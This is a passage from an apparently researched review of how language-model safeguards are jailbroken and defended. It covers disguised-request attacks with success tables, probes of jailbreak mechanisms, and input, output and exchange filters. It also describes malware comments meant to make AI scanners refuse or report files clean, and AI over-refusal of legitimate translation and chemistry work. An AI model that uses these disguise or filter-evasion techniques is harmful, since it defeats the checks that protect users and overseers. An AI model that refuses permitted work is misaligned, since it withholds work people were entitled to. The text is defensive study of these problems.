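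The cue can be wording that doesn't sound harmful. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) examines what is left of harmful training examples once the explicitly harmful words are removed. In the models' internal activity, harmless questions that the models refused were closer to these remnants than harmless questions that they answered. Suppose the bakery trains its assistant to refuse "List the exact quantities in the secret cake". The assistant may learn to react to "list the exact quantities", and then refuse a customer who asks how much salt is in the bread.

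*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) measures how much individual words contribute to refusals. Adding certain words, even just one, can make a refusal less likely even though the request itself stays the same.

### Intent Laundering

Golchin and Wetter (2026) provide striking evidence about cues in *Intent Laundering*. They first examined AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests that developers and researchers use to test safety. Both contain a lot of overtly criminal language. Some of it is harmful in itself, such as "steal", and some becomes suspicious in context, such as "without getting caught". Golchin and Wetter argue that even unskilled attackers rarely incriminate themselves so plainly.

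AdvBench also contains many near-duplicates. The researchers converted each request into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared every pair. At a similarity of 0.95, more than 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests had a near-duplicate, and at 0.99 more than 11% did. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench was unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. HarmBench had far fewer duplicates, with 16% at that threshold, compared with 3.5% for its own comparison sample. Some of the similarity in AdvBench probably comes from stock openings that many requests share. Even so, Golchin and Wetter kept only 207 of its requests after removing duplicates at a threshold of 0.9. Fu and colleagues and Yong and colleagues both started from all 520, so their results rest on fewer distinct requests than the total suggests.

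To test whether models were reacting to the cues, Golchin and Wetter had GPT-5.1 rewrite each request in neutral language and move it from the real world into a fictional or abstract setting. The aim was to imply the harmful purpose without stating it. GPT-5.1 then judged the replies. A reply to a rewritten request counted as a success only if it was both unsafe and practical enough to apply in the real world. These are the attack success rates for five of the ten models, with one attempt per request:

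| Model | AdvBench, original | AdvBench, rewritten | HarmBench, original | HarmBench, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.93% | 82.61% | 11.00% | 78.50% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 2.42% | 79.71% | 8.50% | 70.50% |
| Grok 4 | 17.87% | 90.82% | 36.00% | 80.00% |
| GPT-4o | 0.00% | 81.18% | 0.50% | 89.00% |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.48% | 86.96% | 4.00% | 70.50% |
| Mean of all ten | 3.86% | 87.54% | 10.55% | 79.10% |

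On a third collection, StrongREJECT, the mean rose from 3.54% to 88.06%. When the researchers kept rewriting the requests that had failed, every model reached between 90% and 100% on every collection. The result from the first rewrite is more informative because it compares one attempt with one attempt. The later figures allow up to five versions of a request, but the researchers didn't send the originals five times for comparison.

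The models also ran with little or no reasoning before answering. Golchin and Wetter considered reasoning unnecessary for these tasks, but reasoning through a request first might reveal what it implies. The results therefore may not apply to models that reason at length, as many current systems do.

### Did the rewrites keep the purpose?

Golchin and Wetter say the rewrites strictly preserve the malicious intent. As a partial guard against drift from that intent, they had GPT-4o write down the purpose of each original request, and the judge scored a reply as safer if it no longer served that purpose. Three human experts rated 100 replies, and their majority verdict agreed with the judge 90% of the time on safety and 94% on practicality.

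This checks the ratings of replies, not the rewrites. It may also be biased, because the judge, unlike the model answering the request, knew the original purpose. Someone who knows that a story about a village baker is really about stealing a recipe will find useful hints in it more easily than someone who doesn't.

A more basic difficulty is that rewording a request can remove every sign of its harmful purpose. A competitor who wants to "steal the bakery's secret recipe" might instead ask to "learn how the bakery makes its cake", which a curious customer could easily ask too. The model has to choose one reply for everybody who might send that text, so more compliance is partly a reasonable response to a more ambiguous request. It is still a failure if the reply reveals something that no member of the public should have, which may well be the case for the most dangerous requests.

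The rewrites also changed more than the cues. Fiction is itself a well-known disguise, and Golchin and Wetter did not test neutral wording without the new setting. Their results show that models depend heavily on how someone presents a harmful request, but not how much of that dependence is on particular words.

A control experiment in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) suggests that trigger words alone affect refusals much less than actual harm does. The experiment compared AdvBench requests with and without obvious trigger words. A Qwen model refused 100% of both. A second model, which refused less overall, refused 66% of the requests with trigger words and 59% of those without. It refused only 12% of harmless requests that sounded alarming. In a statistical model of these refusals, actual harm had about five times the weight of trigger words (2.83 against 0.55). However, an AdvBench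 request without any listed trigger word is usually still explicit about its aim, so this experiment doesn't show how models respond to the implied requests that Golchin and Wetter tested.

Cues can't fully explain how safeguards respond to transformation tasks either, because in Fu and colleagues' tests the refusal rate changed with the task even when the alarming words in the document stayed the same. Cues may matter more when harmful text is only part of a document. When Chu and colleagues mixed harmful and harmless passages at a constant total length, four of six models became more willing to translate the harmful part as its share shrank. GPT-4 Turbo's rate of harmful replies was 32.2 percentage points higher when a tenth of the document was harmful than when all of it was. A safeguard that responds to the overall density of alarming language would produce this pattern.

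### One internal cause or several?

If all jailbreaks worked by suppressing the same internal signal, a detector that had learned to recognise some of them should recognise the others. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested this on five open-weight models. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and report 10,800 attempts. (Since 35 × 300 is 10,500, the total may include the 300 requests in their original form.)

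For each attempt, the researchers recorded the model's internal activity after it had read the prompt and before it began to answer. They then trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict from this activity whether the attack will succeed. The simplest kind calculates

P(success) = σ(w·x + b)

where x is the recorded activity, w is a set of learned weights, b sets the threshold, and σ turns the result into a probability. More complex probes can also detect non-linear patterns, in which the meaning of one part of the activity depends on another.

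The probes were right more than 80% of the time for three models and at least 70% for the other two when tested on attack methods included in their training. Guessing would give 50%. Kirch and colleagues then withheld each of the ten most successful methods from training in turn and tested the probes on it. Mean accuracy ranged from 41% to 79%, depending on the model and the kind of probe. The highest figures all came from Ministral, which had no explicit safety training. No kind of probe averaged more than 64% for any of the other four models.

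This counts against a single internal cause, though not decisively. Accuracy depends on the threshold b as well as the weights w. A probe could rank a new method's attempts correctly and still have a misplaced threshold, as the harm classifier did in low-resource languages. A misplaced threshold explains accuracy below 50% more easily than a complete absence of information does. In a 2024 workshop version of the study, Kirch, Field and Casper tested only Gemma, and successful attacks made up half of every test set. Accuracy on withheld methods averaged 64% for linear probes and 59% for non-linear ones, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

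A further experiment suggests that attacks do have something in common. Kirch and colleagues shifted the models' internal activity in the direction that a non-linear probe associated with failed attacks. Average compliance with 100 plainly worded harmful requests fell from 21.0% to 4.8%. Shifting it in the opposite direction raised compliance to 41.0%. The probe was trained on a mixture of attacks, yet using it this way affected undisguised requests, so some of what it learned was not specific to one method. The researchers accept that there may be universal features that their probes could not find. The attacks they describe include role play and altered spelling, so it is also unknown whether translation and classification disguises share a mechanism with those attacks or with each other.

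### Different causes, different remedies

The explanations matter to a defender because a remedy for one cause may do nothing about another.

| Explanation | What should help | What should not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Competing objectives | Changing what training rewards | A larger model with the same training goals |
| Poor task coverage | Safety training on harmful and harmless documents across many jobs | More refusals of direct questions |
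| Confusion of instructions and data | Marking supplied text, or separating it in the architecture | Refusing more harmful questions |
| Reliance on cues | Examples with similar words but different effects | A longer list of suspicious words |
| Several internal mechanisms | Several safeguards, each tested on unfamiliar attacks | One internal detector trained on known attacks |

OpenAI multiplies scores for safety and helpfulness, which addresses competing objectives but doesn't ensure that training includes enough documents to translate. Broader training does, but other attacks may still work. Wei and colleagues found that Claude v1.3 refused every harmful request presented as role play, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to, and that it also refused a harmless control request in the same form. However, at least one other attack succeeded for each of the 32 harmful requests.

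Wei and colleagues therefore argue for safety-capability parity, meaning that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a filter that can't decode a message can't detect harmful content in it. Parity is probably necessary for translation jobs, but it isn't sufficient, because a model that can recognise harm doesn't always check for it.

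## Which filters catch disguised requests, and what do they cost?

A safety filter checks for harm every time, unlike the model it protects. Filters differ mainly in how much text they examine, from single words to the whole exchange. All of them block some legitimate users, so a defender needs to know how many users a filter wrongly blocks as well as how many attacks it stops.

### Word lists

The bakery's word filter blocked the customer and the clerk, but let the competitor through as long as he avoided the word "recipe". A word list takes almost no compute to run, though, and it can still be useful if a match triggers closer review instead of a refusal.

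Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, used a list of alarming words to pick out the replies most worth reading. They were trying to stop models from helping anyone build a bomb, a subject they chose partly because a word filter couldn't handle it. They counted the listed words in each reply, then set aside replies with very few, which were probably harmless, and replies with far too many, which could be repetitive nonsense. People then read a random sample of the rest and decided which replies were harmful.

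### Filters that read the request

An input filter built on a language model can check the whole message. It can detect that the customer has pasted in a recipe to translate and the clerk a card to label, so it should let both through. It can also detect that the competitor wants a translation of a text he hasn't supplied. But the filter runs before the assistant replies, and blocking him prevents nothing if the assistant would only have replied with a request for the text. The filter might also block a customer who forgot to paste in her grandmother's recipe, because her message would be almost the same as his.

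An input filter can pass a request on with a warning instead of blocking it. *Safety Context Injection* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that blocks plainly dangerous requests and attaches a risk report to the others for the protected model to read before it answers. A quick version of the guard reads the request once and fills in a standard form of about 28 tokens, giving a safety level and any risk categories. A slower version is an agent that can search for known attack patterns, identify the people and things a request mentions, and consult other classifiers. Its reports average about 186 or 303 tokens, depending on which model runs the agent.

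The researchers tested both versions on four models with five kinds of attack. These are the attack success rates for one of the models, Qwen3-Thinking, on requests from AdvBench:

| Kind of attack | No guard | Quick guard | Agent run by DeepSeek-V3.2 | Agent run by GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citing authorities | 82% | 20% | 7% | 25% |
| Disguising the request | 98% | 67% | 1% | 15% |
| Telling a story in one message | 75% | 46% | 7% | 26% |
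| Telling a story over several messages | 100% | 69% | 54% | 50% |
| Misdirecting the model's reasoning | 88% | 70% | 54% | 27% |

The agent usually did better than the quick guard, but neither of the models running it was best against every attack. In one case, a request for guidance on identity theft included a lot of talk about educating students. The quick guard reported that the request was safe, and the protected model praised the user's plan. A mistaken report could be worse than none, because it signals to the model that the request has already been checked.

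These success rates come from checking replies against a list of refusal phrases, and they look inflated. Before any defence, 82% of the attacks that cited authorities counted as successes. Yet a separate judge gave the same model's replies an average harm score of 1.00 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 1 means a refusal or a safe redirection. By that judge's standard, almost none of the successful attacks produced anything harmful. Xu and colleagues also tested no harmless requests, so a guard that blocked everything would have scored perfectly, and we can't tell from the experiment how often the protection would block ordinary users. They also didn't measure translation or labelling disguises separately.

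### Filters that read the reply

An output filter lets the clerk's label through because the word "secret" isn't a recipe. But if the filter checks only for recipes, it can't distinguish the customer from the competitor, so it has to block both or neither.

The bakery's case is unusually easy because the bakery knows exactly which text it wants to protect. Its filter can compare every reply with the house recipe, in any language the filter handles well, and block that recipe while letting the one for plum cake through. A developer that wants to withhold weapons instructions has no single text to compare replies with, so its filter has to recognize a whole category.

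Timing is also a problem. Most chatbots display a reply while the model is still writing it, so an output filter has to judge unfinished text. One solution is to estimate, after each token t, the probability pₜ that the complete reply will be harmful. The system stops the reply as soon as

max(p₁, p₂, …, pₜ) > threshold

The formula uses the highest estimate so far because the software can't take back words that the user has already read.

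### Anthropic's classifiers of 2025

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic built that kind of output filter and paired it with an input filter. They started from a "constitution", a set of written lists of restricted and permitted content. For chemical weapons, restricted content includes obtaining controlled chemicals and scaling up production, while common medicines and the chemistry of baking are permitted.

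A model without refusal training then wrote requests and replies for each category. The researchers expanded this set by translating and paraphrasing the examples and adding known jailbreak techniques to them, then trained the two classifiers on the results. When the policy changes, they can edit the lists and generate new examples without collecting any by hand.

Adding examples from the permitted list to the training data was essential, and improved the classifiers' robustness by more than 40%. A classifier trained on plenty of harmless chemistry can use a stricter threshold without blocking it. The researchers also got better results starting from a model that had only been pre-trained than from one that had also been safety-trained. They suspect that safety training had biased the second model, for example towards treating all discussion of explosives as harmful.

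The best-known results from this work come from two different systems. The first was a prototype that Anthropic invited 405 people to attack, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that gets detailed answers to most questions on a dangerous subject. About 183 people actively participated, for an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, which was too much for a commercial product.

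Anthropic tested the second system, which was practical to use, with automatically generated jailbreaks, including kinds missing from the training data. The attack success rate fell from 86% to under 5%. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The filters added 23.7% to the computing required. The thousands of hours of human attacks were on the first system, so they don't show that a filter with this low refusal rate can resist determined people.

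A smaller experiment measured the effect of adding the two filters one at a time. Of a sample of prompts from the human attacks, 14% succeeded against a model with refusal training alone. Adding the input filter reduced this to 2%, and then adding the output filter reduced it to 0.5%. The input filter seems to account for most of the reduction, although the output filter might have caught many of the same attacks if the researchers had added it first.

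Stopping a reply partway through mostly worked, but in 1.17% of automated attacks the user would have seen harmful information before the filter stopped the reply. During the human attacks, a software fault let through up to 128 more tokens after the filter raised an alarm. One attacker appeared to have found a universal jailbreak until the researchers traced the result to this fault. A company that tests only the classifier would miss this kind of fault.

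Using separate filters also led Anthropic to block some innocent work on purpose. An output filter can't decode a reply in a private code if only the request explains the code. The instructions for the input filter therefore count any attempt to teach the model a cipher or a new language as harmful, whatever the content. This rule also catches a novelist who wants help translating dialogue into an invented language. However, the same instructions give a cake recipe as an example of something that could conceal a chemical weapon but should pass unless the conversation is obviously strange.

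### Filters that read the whole exchange

An exchange filter has enough information to treat all three bakery users correctly, because only the competitor receives a recipe he didn't supply. The filter must still learn to compare the reply with the supplied text, which a filter that checks only for dangerous subjects would not do.

The graders for Wang and colleagues counted a reply as harmful only if it added technical information missing from the user's message and gave enough detail for a young teenager to build a lethal bomb. This is close to the condition D(y) ⊆ D(x) from OpenAI's transformation exception, with a minimum level of danger added. The study's automatic filter used a blunter rule and could flag bomb content that didn't meet all the graders' conditions.

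That filter was an early exchange filter, which the researchers called a transcript classifier. They compared it with refusal training, extra training on known attacks, and five existing classifiers. Every defence failed against at least one kind of attack. One existing classifier, built on GPT-4o, did well until an attack made the model include text aimed at the classifier in its reply, and then it failed completely. A filter built on a language model is also doing a classification task, so it can mistake the text it is judging for an instruction.

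The new filter put random markers around the conversation to prevent this. It resisted that attack, but one of 321 previously published jailbreaks still got past it. The study's main table gives it 100%, the worst possible score. The score is the share of harmless requests a filter would refuse if its threshold were strict enough to stop every successful attack. The new filter answered only yes or no and had no threshold to adjust, so it could stop the last attack only by refusing every request. The score is correct under that rule, but it doesn't reflect that the filter missed only one of the 321 jailbreaks.

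By January 2026, Anthropic had replaced its separate filters with an exchange filter. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could exploit the old pair by spreading a harmful request across innocent-looking text, or by having the model disguise its answer so that nobody could interpret it without the request. Both tactics also made the model perform worse. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one such attack and to 49% under another. The researchers did not find this very reassuring, because the difference between the two suggests that someone could find an attack that lowers performance less.

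Paid attackers then tried to get answers to eight dangerous questions. The researchers counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. The table compares the old pair with three versions of the exchange filter.

| System | Computing cost (old pair = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attack queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
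|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange filter | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange filter | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two-stage filter with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The simple exchange filter had about half as many vulnerabilities per query as the old pair, but that rate is based on only two vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries. At the old pair's rate, the same number of queries would turn up about four vulnerabilities on average, and two or fewer about a fifth of the time. The evidence for exchange filters is stronger when all three versions are combined, with eight vulnerabilities in almost a million queries.

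The fall in cost is much clearer. In the two-stage design, a cheap classifier checks everything and passes anything suspicious to a better one. The cheap classifier can afford to be jumpy because it refuses nobody. In the final version, the first stage is a probe that reads the protected model's own internal activity. The model has to produce this activity anyway, so the probe adds almost nothing to the cost. It passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the system combined the two scores:

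final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe is also less sensitive to single alarming words because the researchers averaged its scores over 16 tokens at a time during training. Suppose one such word scores 8, where anything above 0 counts as harmful, and the 15 tokens around it each score −2. The average is about −1.4, so the word alone doesn't raise an alarm, though a long run of dangerous instructions would.

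In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final version, testers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. Experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the earlier two-stage version, using automated tools and considerable effort. The final version's refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, during which the filter recorded what it would have blocked but blocked nothing. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but the old pair refused only 0.073% in their own comparison, which suggests a smaller improvement.

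All of these tests concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the results don't show how the filter handles requests disguised as translation or labelling in particular. The filter would also let the bakery's competitor through, because cake isn't one of its restricted subjects.

### Filters for a company's own rules

A bakery would need a filter trained on its own policy. *PAM* (Fatehkia, Altinisik and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to build one. Language models write sample requests for each rule, write replies that follow or break the rule, and score each reply from 1 to 5 for compliance. A small model with 2 billion parameters then learns to predict the scores from the request and the reply together. It scores compliance with each rule separately, so the bakery can be stricter about secret recipes than about tone.

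On seven public safety tests, the filter had an average F1 score of 0.83, close to the best larger filter's 0.84. The researchers also wrote tests for four more specific policies. The filter scored 0.88 on respecting vegan diets, 0.78 on limiting medical advice, 0.63 on protecting children under 13 and 0.54 on respecting local culture. Clear rules seem easier to learn than vague ones. On local culture, the filter still outperformed the general-purpose filters, which read a policy each time they make a decision and scored no higher than 0.46.

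The new filter took about a hundredth of a second per exchange and was 5 to 100 times faster than the filters it was compared with. Part of the advantage comes from its small size, but a version of the same size that wrote out its reasoning took five times as long. The tests used fixed sets of examples, so high scores on them don't show how the filter would cope with people actively trying to get past it.

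The project also encountered over-refusal. To train a filter for Arabic as well as English, Fatehkia and colleagues asked a Qwen model to translate their examples, including the unsafe ones. It sometimes refused, so they used Google Translate instead. The refusals withheld no information from them, since they already had the text and could use another translator. OpenAI makes the same argument for its transformation exception.

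### Why most alarms can be false

When misuse is rare, even a very accurate filter can raise alarms that are nearly all false. Suppose a company receives 10 million translation requests, of which 1,000 are misuse, and its filter catches 95% of the misuse and wrongly flags 0.5% of the legitimate requests. The filter would flag 950 cases of misuse and about 50,000 legitimate requests, so about 98% of its alarms would be false.

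| | Misuse | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 49,995 | 50,945 |
| Let through | 50 | 9,949,005 | 9,949,055 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 50,945 flags are right, or 1.9%. In general, if π is the share of requests that are misuse, r the share of misuse that the filter catches, and f the share of legitimate requests that it wrongly flags, then

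P(misuse given a flag) = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Catching more misuse hardly changes this. Even if the filter caught all 1,000 cases, only 2.0% of its flags would be correct. Reducing false alarms helps far more, since lowering f from 0.5% to 0.05% raises the figure to 16%. For half the flags to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 legitimate requests.

A second filter can help, as the second stage does in Anthropic's design. Suppose it examines only the 50,945 flagged requests, catches 95% of the misuse and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would then flag about 903 cases of misuse and 1,000 legitimate requests, so 47% of its flags would be correct. This works only if the two filters make different mistakes. If both react to the same alarming words, the second will flag most of the same legitimate requests. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and their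 separate classifier agreed less closely than two separate classifiers did, which probably explains why the combination worked well.

A filter can score well in tests and still raise many false alarms in real use, because test sets usually contain a far larger share of harmful examples than real traffic does. For example, a filter that catches 83% of the harmful examples in a test set that is half harmful, and is right in 83% of its alarms, has an F1 score of 0.83. But it has also flagged 17% of the harmless examples. At that rate, it would raise about 1.7 million false alarms on the company's 10 million requests. The company could reduce false alarms by making the filter less sensitive, but the filter would then miss more misuse. Unit 42 gave no false-alarm rate for the content filters it tested, so its results don't show whether running them at their strongest setting would be practical.

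Whether 49,995 false alarms are too many depends on what the filter prevents and what happens to the people it flags. If the system refuses every flagged request, it turns away about 53 legitimate users for every misuse it stops. That is worthwhile only if the average misuse does more than 53 times as much harm as a refused translation. Weapons instructions would easily meet that standard, but a leaked cake recipe probably wouldn't. Having people review the flagged requests instead would take about 1,700 hours at two minutes each, and they would read a lot of harmless private text.

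False alarms are also more common for some kinds of requests than others. Claude already refused 3.6% of real chemistry questions, and Sharma and colleagues found that their filters blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase for traffic as a whole. The filters wrongly flagged 26.05% of a set of very hard chemistry questions, compared with 1.50% of an easier set. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, so the problem may shrink as models improve. In translation, people who handle unpleasant text for a living, such as court translators and content moderators, probably face the highest risk of false alarms. The service could be nearly useless to them even if the average refusal rate is low.

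### When malware makes a scanner refuse

Security companies increasingly use language models to check whether programs are malicious, which is a legitimate classification task on harmful material. In 2026, attackers began to exploit the models' tendency to refuse. Markovic (2026), in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, reported on 31 August that the security company ESET had found a malicious script with a request for help making a nuclear weapon in a comment, which the computer ignores when it runs the program. The attackers apparently hoped that an AI scanner would refuse the request and stop reading before it reached the malicious code.

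ESET's *GuardBreaker*, published on 10 September, attributes the script to UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group that had used it against a target in Ukraine. The script downloads a program that can install further malware. ESET presents the comment as an attempt to stop a scanner, so the case is good evidence that attackers expect AI scanners to refuse, but not that any scanner actually refused.

This attack makes routine work look like a harmful request, the reverse of the competitor's disguise. A filter that reacts to wording can miss the competitor's request and also block harmless work. If someone scribbles "tell me the secret house recipe" on one of the clerk's old recipe cards, the assistant might refuse to label the card, even though the label would reveal nothing. An exchange filter could handle both the card and the malware correctly, because a reply of "secret" or "malicious" contains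 no disallowed content, however alarming the supplied text is.

Other attackers have tried to mislead scanners instead of triggering alarms. ESET describes malicious software packages with false instructions for the model, including one to report the package as clean. Another package repeated a phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently so that the model would reach its text limit before the harmful part.

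In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, Fetterman (2026) traces such methods through 84 malware samples from four families, which Cisco's security researchers collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The earliest family included a comment describing the program as a prime number generator that needed no analysis. At least four other attackers copied the comment word for word. In Cisco's tests, the most effective techniques swayed the result in the attacker's favour about 35% of the time. This figure covers several ways of influencing a model, so it doesn't measure how often a frightening comment alone would make a model refuse.

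Both companies want to keep AI in the process but limit how much depends on it. Juraj Janosik, ESET's vice president for AI, told Markovic that AI needs support from other methods, such as running a program in isolation and watching what it does, which a comment can't affect. Fetterman recommends building scanners that treat text inside a sample as evidence, never as an instruction. He also points out that these messages have to be in plain text for a model to read them, so defenders can always search for them.

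The outcome also depends on how the surrounding software handles a refusal. The frightening comment helps hide the malware if the software treats a missing verdict as a clean result, but draws attention to it if the software sends the file for closer inspection. A word list would be quite good at finding such comments, since there is no obvious reason for a script that installs software to mention nuclear weapons.

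## Should a safeguard judge the user's intent or the effect of the output?

A malware scanner that refuses to scan a file because it contains a comment about nuclear weapons misjudges both what the security company wants and what its own reply would do. Judging either one correctly would be enough to avoid the refusal. In other cases, the user's intent and the effect of the output can call for different decisions, and researchers disagree about which one a safeguard should mainly judge. Part of the disagreement is about wording, because people use "intent" to mean three different things.

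### Goal, plan and effect

The goal of a request is what the user is actually asking for, however it is framed. The user's plan is what they intend to do with the answer. The effect of the output is what the answer would let someone do, regardless of who asked for it. These three differ even in a simple case, such as when a competitor asks for a translation of the house recipe without providing the text.

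| | In the competitor's case | How much the text shows |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | To get the house recipe | Usually most of it |
| Plan | To sell the cake, or perhaps to bake one for his mother | Very little, unless he states it |
| Effect | Anyone who reads the answer can bake the cake | Part of it |

The competitor's goal is easy to work out because only the recipe itself would satisfy his request, but his plan for it is harder to infer. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of a virus human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher and someone hoping to make a virus more dangerous could ask it in exactly the same words, so even a careful reading would not tell them apart.

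A safeguard can judge the effect only in part. A filter can detect that an answer contains baking instructions, but the answer doesn't show who else will read them or what the user has learned elsewhere. Rewording a request thoroughly enough can hide even its goal, as may have happened in some of Golchin and Wetter's rewrites.

### Asking the model to state the goal first

Models refuse plain harmful requests much more reliably than disguised ones. This is the argument for inferring intent, since a model that first states the user's goal in plain words can then judge a request that resembles those it was trained to refuse.

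Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2024) tested this with a two-turn method in *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender*. In the first turn, the model receives the user's message and an instruction to state the message's essential intention, paying attention to safety, ethics and legality. In the second, it receives the whole exchange so far and an instruction to answer the original message within safety policy, keeping that intention in mind. The bakery's assistant would first write something like "The user wants the text of the house recipe", and then decide whether to supply it.

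The eight models in the study are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The average attack success rate fell by 48.2 percentage points. For the five models easiest to attack, it fell from 72.7% to 3.79%. In four of the five sets of attacks, the researchers counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, so part of the fall may reflect changes in the models' wording.

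It is also unclear how much of the protection came from reading the user's intent. The researchers replaced the stated intentions with a placeholder or random words. Even when every intention was wrong, one set of attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time, compared with up to 60.0% against undefended models such as Vicuna 13B. The instruction to follow safety policy may explain some of this. But a simpler defence that only reminded models about safety left Vicuna 7B with an average attack success rate of 48.0%, compared with 2.85% for intention analysis.

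Zhang and colleagues also found that their method reduced the weight the model's internal calculations gave to the disguise. Perhaps almost any writing between the attacker's text and the model's answer, followed by a fresh instruction, weakens the influence of the attacker's text. If so, intention analysis works partly by priming the model in the defender's favor.

A model could state the goal correctly and still give a harmful answer. Among models that recognised nearly every goal, the share of harmful final answers ranged from 0.3% to 19.3%. The method also took longer and sometimes made ordinary answers worse. Llama 3 8B's win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell from 78.8% to 69.6%, though Vicuna 13B's rose slightly. These tests used everyday questions, so they don't show how the method would handle a moderator's request to label a page of abuse.

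### Working backwards from a draft answer

An attacker chooses the wording of his message but has less control over the wording of the answer. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, use the answer to reconstruct the request:

1. The model drafts an answer. If the draft is a refusal, the user gets a refusal.
2. A second model, which receives only the draft, guesses what request led to it. If several guesses fit, it picks the most harmful.
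3. The software checks whether the guess fits the draft. If it doesn't, the user gets the draft.
4. If the guess fits, the first model answers the guessed request. If it refuses, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise the user gets the original draft.

The check in step 3 is there to prevent over-refusal caused by bad guesses. If S′ is the guessed request and O₁, …, O_N are the first N tokens of the draft, the software calculates

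l = (1/N) Σ log P(Oᵢ | S′, O₁, …, Oᵢ₋₁)

and ignores the guess if l is −2 or lower. That threshold corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% per token. Without the check, the quality of Vicuna 13B's ordinary answers fell from 6.34 to 6.11 out of 10, and the defence stopped no more attacks. With no defence at all, the quality was 6.80.

One attack automatically rewrites a harmful request until it works. On 50 such requests, it succeeded 92% of the time against Vicuna 13B with no defence and 6% of the time with backtranslation. The latter figure rose to 44% when the attack could adapt to the defended model. The scoring was generous to the defence, because GPT-4 rated each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 10 and only a 10 counted as a successful attack. Backtranslation increased the time per ordinary answer from 42 to 87 seconds, but stopping step 4 after 20 tokens reduced this to 50 seconds.

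Backtranslation should work well against the competitor. The second model would read a draft containing the house recipe and guess that he had asked for the recipe, which the assistant refuses to reveal. But backtranslation could be a serious problem for a court translator. The second model would probably guess from the English text of a threatening letter that the user had asked for a threatening letter, and the first model would refuse to write one. The check in step 3 wouldn't help, because the letter is a likely answer to that request.

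The method ignores the user's message to keep the disguise from affecting the result, but the message also contains the original letter, which is what makes the translation acceptable under the transformation exception. The second model could also receive the supplied text, but an attacker could then use that text to influence its guess.

### Newer ways to find the goal

Later work has tried to infer intent more reliably. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) trains the model to infer the underlying intent before it answers, instead of prompting it to each time. *ARMOR* (2025) has the model identify the attacker's strategy, use that to infer the core intent, and then apply a written policy. In its tests, extracting the right intent was crucial against some strong attacks. This seems to conflict with the finding that intention analysis still worked with random intentions, though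 the two methods and the attacks differ.

*SAID* (2025) extracts the intents in a message, tests each one separately, and rejects the whole message if the model refuses any of them. This is cautious, but it makes wrongful rejections more likely as the number of intents grows. If the model wrongly refuses each harmless intent with probability f, and the errors are independent, the chance of wrongly rejecting a harmless message with m intents is 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ. With f at 2% and three intents, that is about 6%.

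Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reactivating Alignment*, compare the user's message with the answer while the model is still writing it. The software divides both into short overlapping passages and looks for passages in the message that are close in meaning to passages in the answer. It gives the passages in the message weights p and those in the answer weights q, chosen to minimise

pᵀD_xy q − α(pᵀD_xx p + qᵀD_yy q)

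D_xy contains the distances in meaning between the message and the answer, while D_xx and D_yy contain the distances within each. The first term favours close matches, and the second, weighted by α, keeps the selection varied so it doesn't shrink to a single phrase. The software then measures how strongly the selected words activate the model's internal signal for refusal, and stops the answer if the score is too high.

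For Mistral 7B, this reduced the success rate of one attack from 67% to 2%. Wrongful refusals rose only from 0.53% to 1.59% for ordinary questions, but from 1.73% to 24.66% for harmless questions that sound dangerous. The competing defence did worse on the same model, refusing 67.88% of those questions, but refusing about a quarter of them would still obstruct people whose legitimate work sounds dangerous.

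This method also has difficulty with translation. A faithful translation matches all of the supplied text whatever the user wants, so the matching passages could be an attacker's request or a moderator's evidence.

In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) try to separate a prompt's goal from its framing. They built a set of prompts that pairs each goal with several framings and each framing with several goals. They then trained a small network to split the model's internal activity into one part for goal and one for framing. The split was only partial. For Llama 3 8B, differences in goal explained 37% of the variation in the goal part but still 18% in the framing part.

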